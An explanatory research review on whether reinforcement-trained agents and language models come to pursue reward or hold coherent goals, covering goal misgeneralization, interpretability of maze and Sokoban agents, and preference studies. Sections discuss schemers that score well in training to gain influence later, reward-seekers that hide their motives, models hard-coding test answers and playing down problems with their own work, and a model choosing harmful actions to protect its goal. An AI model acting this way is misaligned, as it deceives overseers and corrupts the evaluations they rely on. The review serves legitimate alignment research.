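Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments for the forecast that reward won't become an agent's main goal. The argument was that reward would have to become the main goal early in training, before other values had formed, but the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

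Language models learn in a different order. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of text, which includes descriptions of reward, graders and reinforcement learning, and start reinforcement learning only afterwards. From the first reinforcement learning task, a model can therefore reason about what the grader is likely to check. If attempts that include this reasoning score better, the update makes such reasoning more common. The 2022 essay mentioned that starting from a language model would change things in ways Turner hadn't analysed.

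Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that models will pursue reward, partly because the training text contains many stories about clever AI systems obsessed with reward, and models might come to act out the stereotype. A developer could probably also produce a reward-seeker on purpose, just by telling a model to seek reward during training. Turner still denies that agents aim at reward by definition or that reward functions represent goals, and has published predictions that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

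The revision weakens the forecast considerably. The original argument gave a reason to expect that thoughts about reward would be absent when training began. Without that reason, the forecast depends on how common such thoughts are at the start and how much they help.

### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, start from the second of these in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their model treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. To predict which motives training will favour, we ask what a system with each motive would do, and whether training would reward that behaviour.

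Suppose a model writes code and gets a reward of 1 for each of ten tests that the code passes. One test is faulty and rejects correct code. Here is how four motives would do:

| The model's motive | What it does about the faulty test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code, as the developers intend | Fails it | 9 |
| Get as much reward as possible | Makes the code pass | 10 |
| Gain influence later, and so do well in training now | Makes the code pass | 10 |
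| A mixture of habits, including making every test pass | Makes the code pass | 10 |

Training favours the last three motives equally, and all of them over the one the developers wanted, so we can't tell from high reward in training which of the three a model has. Mallen and Shlegeris call models with the third motive schemers, because they do well in training to achieve something afterwards. The mixtures of habits resemble shards, and can include fixed rules that aren't aimed at any result. The training claim is true of all four models, but the strongest form of the motive claim is true only of the one that wants reward for its own sake.

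Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several other influences that might decide between them:

- *Simplicity.* A single goal that applies everywhere may need fewer of the network's weights than a long list of habits, which favours reward-seekers and schemers.
- *Speed.* Habits are quick. A schemer has to work out each time that scoring well serves its later aim, while a reward-seeker can skip that step.
- *Disuse.* If a schemer never gets a chance to act on its later aim during training, the aim may fade and leave only the pursuit of reward.
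- *Number.* Countless long-term aims would each give a model a reason to score well, so there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers.

The argument from number is the weakest, because the count matters only if training is about equally likely to produce each of these aims, and nobody has shown that it is. The other arguments are plausible but support different conclusions, and nobody knows how strong each influence is in a large network.

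Models also don't try every possible behaviour during training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that many current models finish training without attempting some of the tricks that would have scored well, and so stay closer to what they learned from text. If a model is caught and penalized the first few times it cheats, it may never discover a subtler cheat that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris say their theoretical model won't be much help if motives depend heavily on such early accidents.

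Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a related effect, "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine what it ends up learning. In the pizza and soup example, for instance, if both dishes bring a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, whichever dish the agent picks first becomes more likely, and after many rounds the agent may choose it nearly always. An observer who inferred that the other dish was less rewarding would be wrong.

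### Reward-seekers and fitness-seekers

"Pursuing reward" can also mean several things, and whether training favours a motive can depend on what else the system is able to do. For example, an AI system might want the reward number in a log file to be high. If it edits the log without affecting the number that the training algorithm uses, training won't strengthen this motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen the motive.

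Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seekers" for reward-seekers and systems that pursue something closely related. One kind seeks high reward over its whole current task. Another seeks a high return for its current action, since policy-gradient algorithms strengthen each action in proportion to the return that follows it. These two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm doesn't discount it. A third kind tries to get developers to use it, and would give up reward if that helped.

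Developers could try to tell these apart by honestly offering a system high reward for doing something the developers don't want. In theory, a system that cares only about its current reward will accept, even if this leads the developers to retrain it. A system that wants to be put to use should refuse, since accepting would give it away. The test is less informative if the system doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep training away the reward-seekers they can detect may end up with systems better at hiding their motives.

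It isn't obvious what a reward-seeker would do once training is over and no more rewards are coming. It might act as though it could still be in training, in which case its behaviour would hardly change. It is also unclear whether it would care about rewards on later tasks. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning favours systems that care only about reward on the current task, but considers systems that also care about later rewards moderately likely. So people who agree that a system seeks reward may still disagree about what it will do next.

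Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Its examples include models hard-coding test answers and playing down problems with their own work. A mixture of bad habits could produce the same behaviour. Fitness-seeking becomes the better explanation if a model also finds the rewarded shortcut in kinds of tasks it never trained on, where it has no ready-made habit to follow.

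### When varied training favours reward-seeking

New tasks are the main reason to expect reward-seeking to beat a mixture of habits. A habit that works in one task may be useless in the next, whereas a model that asks what the grader wants can ask it anywhere. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward on a task is

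p × R + (1 − p) × L,

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. L measures "local skill", meaning habits that work on this task but may not carry over to others.

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1 percent of its attempts (p = 0.01), and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 (R), while the rest rely on local skill and earn 0.4 (L). Expected reward is then 0.402. Attempts that involve reasoning about reward do better, so training makes them more common. But the model improves at both kinds of attempt, and 99 percent of its practice goes into local skill. If local skill becomes nearly perfect before p has grown much, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and stays rare.

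Now suppose the model trains on 100 such tasks at once, and that skill at working out what earns reward carries over completely between tasks, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. The practice in reasoning about reward adds up to 100 × 0.01, or 1 task's worth, which is about the same as the 0.99 that goes into local skill on each task. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about ten times as much. Reward-seeking can therefore win out over local skill on a large set of tasks even though it would have lost on each task alone.

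*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more tasks are needed. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same pattern.

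These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. Other general skills could meet both conditions. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks, and a model that relies on it isn't seeking reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that if developers use only a few kinds of grader, a model could score well by learning one habit for each kind. The mathematical model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task never makes reasoning about reward more effective, which its author considers unrealistic.

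*Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions on a small language model. Researchers would first train it to reason about reward at a known rate, and choose tasks where this is known to help. They would then train copies on one task or on many, and measure how well reasoning about reward and ordinary skill each carry over to tasks outside the training set. If reasoning about reward carried over no better than ordinary skill, the argument that varied training favours reward-seekers would be much weaker. If it carried over better and became dominant, researchers would still need to find out whether the language model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the mathematical model counts both as reward-seeking.

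## Simple trained agents whose goals can be examined

Arguments about which motives training favours can't establish what any particular agent has learned, but researchers can investigate this more directly in small agents that play simple games. In these games, researchers choose the reward, can move the rewarded object after training, and can read and edit the activity inside the agent's network.

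### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

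Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward specified. It differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct and the agent scored badly on it. In every training level, running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward alone did not favour either. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity when two reward functions fit the observed behaviour.

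The coin often lies on the way to the end, so even an agent that ignores it will sometimes pick it up. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got it slightly more often just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

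If such levels are extremely rare, ordinary training may still not correct the agent's behavior on them. If one level in 10,000 has its coin in the middle, an agent that runs past the coin loses 10 points on that level, but only 0.001 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that instead tries to minimize the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible score, which is 10 points for this agent. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust to goal misgeneralization than standard training.

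### What the CoinRun agent was pursuing

CoinRun shows that the training reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, but running past the coin is consistent with several goals. The agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. It might even have been seeking reward, if it had learned to expect reward there.

To distinguish the first two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

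This result also bears on the third possibility. The training method uses a second output of the network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. An agent that chose its moves to reach the highest predicted return would have stopped there or come back. This is fairly good evidence against the motive claim for this agent, although the part of the network that picks moves could contain another prediction of reward that nobody has found. The agent may also have had no goal at all, only a habit of moving right whenever the way was clear.

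In another experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys could not bring it any more reward. It sometimes even tried to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that showed its inventory.

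### The maze agent and its cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), from a project that Turner supervised, examines the internal workings of one of these agents. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

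"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports on about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so a model that always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps.

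The network processes the maze through channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels had high values wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mostly by tracking the cheese.

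The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network. The agent then often walked to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

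Another edit made the agent pursue the cheese less, and a separate one drew it more strongly to the top right. The two edits also worked when applied together. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, each active in different contexts, as shard theory predicts for a simple learner.

A single utility function could still explain this behavior if the agent values both the cheese and the corner, and goes to the cheese when it is close enough. But the effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but may take many steps to reach. We would expect this effect if seeing nearby cheese triggers the agent to pursue it. However, predictions based on the three distances were still wrong for nearly a fifth of the agent's choices, and the researchers found channels for only one of the two proposed goals.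 The attraction to the corner might just be a habit of moving up and right.

### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

An agent with several learned attractions can still make fairly consistent choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then trained on a second object. Finally, each agent had to choose between the objects in 276 pairs, with 100 mazes per pair.

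Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and applied Boltzmann rationality, the model of choice from the coffee and tea example:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the agent should choose A over B, and B over C, about 73 percent of the time, and A over C about 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73 percent of the rest. This supports the as-if claim, since the agents could easily have failed the test. The training reward never covered choices between most of these objects.

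However, the scores reflect more than the most recent reward. Agents still favoured features of their first object after training on a second one, even when the two shared no features. They also tended to favour shape over colour. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 percent of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the objects as well as on the reward. Brown and Young used only one network design and trained each agent only once.

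### Planning in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it with a model-free method, meaning that nothing in the design required the networks to predict the results of their moves. The networks still solved more levels when they had extra time before the first move, as if they were planning.

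*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans in a network of this kind. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The plans they revealed grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

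A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter and the long route as its next step. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. On average, random edits of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

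In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar results on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended 49 percent of the time, or 82 percent if any of the three other directions counted as a success. When they stopped editing, the network usually switched back to a better plan.

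They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, though it lost 0.1 points for each step. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave it six steps to think without penalty, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to accept a small penalty for a better chance of finishing the level, as a reward maximizer should.

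But the agent may not be planning in order to maximize reward. In the 2024 study, the researchers couldn't find any representation of how much reward a plan would bring. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) reports something similar to such a representation in the same network. Competing paths suppress each other, and the network follows the strongest. A path gains strength when it reaches a target and loses strength when it meets an obstacle, but its strength doesn't reflect the reward lost with each step. The network usually prefers short paths only because plans spread a few squares at a time, so a short path tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

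The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its goal seems to be getting boxes onto targets, which is close but not identical to the training reward. A defender of the motive claim could argue that the strength of a path is a rough prediction of reward, since nearly all the positive reward comes from boxes on targets. These experiments can't rule that out, because the agent was never rewarded for anything that conflicted with moving boxes to targets.

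Restricting Turner's argument to model-free methods doesn't exclude every agent that plans, since a model-free method produced these networks.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, which is thousands of times larger than the Sokoban networks. They didn't train it on the task. They prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, so they were testing whether the model pursues a goal it has been given rather than one it learned from reward in the grid.

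The model's moves were optimal 97 percent of the time on small grids and 79 percent of the time on the largest. The earlier finding that rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference is evidence against the model having a fixed habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right.

When GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. It rarely made the detours described earlier towards a key that opened nothing. About 97 percent of its moves in that test were optimal, and some of the others would have gone towards the key by chance. But in another test, where two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent that hoarded keys learned to do so from rewards in its own maze, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's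 tendency to go towards keys came from earlier training.

Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They classified about 70 to 76 percent of squares correctly, but often missed walls. Their predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good and some matches would occur by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

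The evidence for a plan is weaker. A probe of the model's activity before it wrote out its reasoning identified the next move 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It identified all of the next five moves correctly in only 7 percent of cases, though the rate for guessing would be about 0.1 percent. After the reasoning, the probe identified the next move 66 percent of the time, but the map was harder to decode from the model's activity. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then focus on its next step.

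Unlike the edits to the maze and Sokoban networks, edits to a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect. Arghal and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place, and the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in all the layers at once always changed the move. The information is therefore probably spread across layers. The study doesn't show that the model uses the particular maps and plans that the probes decoded.

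### From small networks to large models

The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the claim that training on a reward always produces an agent that pursues what the reward specifies. But we can't infer from one example how often other systems will learn the wrong goal, especially since the researchers designed the training levels to make this likely.

It is also risky to infer from these agents that language models won't pursue reward. The maze agent's only input is a picture of the maze. Reward changes its weights during training but never appears in the picture, so the agent has no way to learn what reward is. Language models can learn what reward is from the text they train on, as Turner acknowledges in his revised forecast.

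The methods may not carry over easily either. The networks for mazes and Sokoban preserve the layout of the board, so a researcher can see a channel activate where the cheese is, but aims such as writing correct code or satisfying a grader have no location. Researchers also have to choose which goals to probe for, and a probe for one goal won't reveal others they haven't thought of.

Even a successful probe for "what the grader will check" wouldn't show that the model's goal is to satisfy the grader, because a model whose only goal was to write correct code might represent this too. Researchers would need to edit that representation, as Mini and colleagues did with their agent's representation of the cheese, and see whether the model wrote incorrect code to pass the checks it now expected.

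## Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers can also study a model's preferences by asking it to choose between outcomes. Three possible findings are easy to confuse. The model's choices may fit a single ranking, the ranking may predict choices unlike the ones used to construct it, and the ranking may affect what the model does when nobody is asking which outcome it prefers. For example, a model could consistently rank saving pandas above saving tigers, yet not write a better essay when doing so would save a panda.

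### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

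They then fitted a random-utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the averages are 1 for pizza, 0 for soup and −1 for salad, and every variance is 0.5. The model should then choose pizza over soup 84 percent of the time, soup over salad 84 percent of the time, and pizza over salad 98 percent of the time. If it usually chose salad over pizza instead, no averages and variances would fit all three results.

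Held-out accuracy measures how well the fitted utilities predict answers that the researchers did not use for fitting. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the model mostly chose the outcome with the higher average utility. Guessing would be right half the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models got larger, accuracy rose steadily and preference cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent if coin tosses decided the choices.

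This is good evidence that the larger models' answers fit a ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking extends to new cases, because both outcomes in a held-out pair also appear in pairs the researchers used for fitting. Combining answers from the two orders in which the outcomes are presented can also hide an inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent between them.

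In the most alarming result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of N lives from each country. Because the curve is logarithmic, differences in utility translate into ratios of lives. If a is 1 for both countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, the implied exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10, however many lives are at stake. GPT-4o might deny this preference if asked directly. The researchers inferred the exchange rate from many separate answers, and how much it matters depends on whether the ranking behind it influences anything else the model does.

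Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's rankings predict how it acts. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a painting is still answering a question about preferences, so this test is only slightly closer to action than ranking is.

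### Making an outcome slightly better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these rankings extend to new cases by altering the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A (A+) to B. A model that prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+, has circular preferences.

For each outcome, the researchers identified one feature that makes it desirable, then used a language model to write three versions with less of that feature and three with more. An outcome about a polluted river, for example, might range from slightly less pollution to water clean enough to drink. After checking their quality, the researchers kept 100 of these seven-step series. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements about other outcomes, 20 times each, which produced 3,000 curves for each model.

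A curve passes if the model never chooses a higher step less often than the one below it. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent pass. If the fifth were 48 percent instead of 65, the whole curve would fail. These are the pass rates of six models, with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
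| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less so. Larger models were not consistently more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. But that comparison covers only three sizes, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so it isn't enough to determine whether coherence generally rises with scale.

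The models understood the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99 percent of the time. Its choices contradicted that ordering only when it was comparing the steps with something else.

Still, most failures were departures from a real trend. On average, a curve that never falls accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates. Knowing the step also helped predict held-out choices for about 95 percent of the ladders. So the rankings extend to new cases, but only roughly.

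A completely flat curve passes, so a high pass rate may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. This may be true of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate but whose average win rates barely changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. A curve can also dip even if the average utility rises at every step. For example, by the formula above, an outcome with an average utility of 1 and a variance of 0.5 beats an outcome with an average of 0 and the same variance 84 percent of the time. If an improvement raises the first outcome's average to 1.2 but its variance to 3.5, it wins only 73 percent of the time. A dip is therefore evidence against a precise, stable ranking, but it doesn't rule out every random-utility model.

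Coherence also varied with the subject. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68 percent for outcomes about life and species and 38 percent for outcomes about personal freedom. With reasoning, the first rate rose to 89 percent, while the second barely changed, at 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If they are right, a model may have something close to a ranking on some subjects but not on others.

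The prompt can change a model's preferences too. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and found that those that reasoned before answering complied more often. One of them, Qwen3-4B, normally chose between a gamble and a sure payment by comparing their average payoffs. But it almost never gambled when the prompt told it to feel fear, and when told to feel anger it sometimes gambled even though the sure payment was worth more. An observer who inferred its attitude to risk under one prompt would predict its choices badly under another.

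### Asking for the same value in two ways

A ranking that extends to new cases should also stay the same when the question is asked in a different form. People often fail this test, for example by choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a similar test, describing a person's tastes and asking how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers are judgments about somebody else, so a model could give inconsistent answers and still have consistent preferences of its own.

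For some questions, the model had to give the most the person would pay for one item. Others listed two items with prices, and the model had to give how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for flight A and $350 for flight B, and the flights cost $200 and $220. Flight A is then worth $100 more than it costs and flight B $130 more, so B's price would have to rise by $30. If the model answers $60, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

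For each model, Ford and colleagues looked for the item values that best fitted its answers, but no set of values fitted them all. Five of the six models were inconsistent in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth was inconsistent in four. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was about 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 percent of comparisons. A utility function might therefore summarise a model's answers about flights tolerably well, but it would summarise its answers about hotels poorly.

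### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects its actions. They first reproduced the earlier result. Seven models made choices about political policies and about saving people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and various animals. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out answers with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent.

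The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and an otherwise identical prompt offered one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

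The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Offering outcomes further apart in the ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason on the essay task.

This result would mean little if the models were already doing their best or the judges couldn't recognize better work. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman added a plain request for effort to some prompts without changing the promised outcome. The judges preferred the work done with this request 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even when the prompt just called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", the judges preferred its work in 61.2 percent of comparisons.

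The models also did no better when offered an outcome they ranked highly than when offered nothing, and it's hard to see why someone who cared about saving 1,000 people would ignore the chance to do it. A defender of the rankings could more easily explain why the models did no better for the preferred outcome in a pair, since both outcomes were usually good. A person who would rather save 1,000 people in one country than 1,000 in another might still work equally hard for either.

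The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But when the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated outcome, so a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's writing. This doesn't show that the model's ranking caused the effect, because Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, without using each model's ranking.

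The fitted utilities predict the models' answers to survey questions well, but in the experiment they did not predict the quality of the models' essays at all. This is a serious problem for the view that the utilities describe what a model is trying to achieve. An agent that maximized them would write a better essay if that made a highly ranked outcome more likely, at least when the extra effort had little downside. The models were able to write better essays, since they did so when asked to make an effort.

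Models' preferences may affect their other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

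Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say they would do. An earlier study compared language models' general moral opinions with their decisions in specific scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and called the decisions revealed preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that these decisions are still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

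In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one that required exactly twice as much work. They were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as converting temperatures, than of a creative task with answers of the same length, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. In these cases, a preference affects action by determining which task the model does. The experiments don't show whether models do their preferred tasks better.

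Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles when they chose between questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models, however, tended to choose whichever option appeared in a particular position, which can create cycles by itself. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for workplace tasks, and the latter was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues reply that choosing by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That's fair, but part of the apparent rise in coherence could come from models losing this bias rather than acquiring more definite values.

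Models' stated priorities can also differ from those their decisions imply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which relative penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions.

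The option with the lowest expected cost, calculated from these inferred costs and the model's own probabilities, matched 61 to 82 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. When the calculation used the costs that models reported when asked, the match was only 24 to 60 percent. This comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain cases, which is easy to fit. Even so, a model's reported priorities seem to be a poor guide to its decisions.

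### Weighing a goal against a harm

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found better evidence that a ranking can extend to new cases, though in only one model, Qwen2.5-32B. They asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful acts was more severe. From its answers, they scored the importance of 14 goals and the severity of 18 harms. They then gave the model 252 conflicts in which it had to either commit one of the harms or lose one of the goals.

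A simple formula described its choices fairly well:

preference for the harmful act = α + β_G × importance of the goal − β_H × severity of the harm.

Here the preference is measured in log-odds, and α, β_G and β_H are constants fitted to some of the conflicts. The formula explained 55.8 percent of the variation in preference across the remaining conflicts, compared with 23.4 percent using only the goals and 30.2 percent using only the harms. It did almost as well for goals or harms left out of the fit entirely. This is impressive because the scores came from questions that never set a goal against a harm. We would expect this result if the model weighed the two against each other.

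Jaipersaud and Creager next tested whether the model would act on its choice. After it had answered "A" or "B", they told it to carry out one of the options by calling a software tool. It called the harmful tool about 98 percent of the time when it had answered in favour of the harm, and 3 percent of the time when it had refused.

To measure how closely a model's actions match its answers, the researchers often inserted the answer themselves. The model acted in line with these answers even when it would rarely have given them itself. The close match may therefore come largely from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it appears to have said, and less from a preference that produces both the answer and the action.

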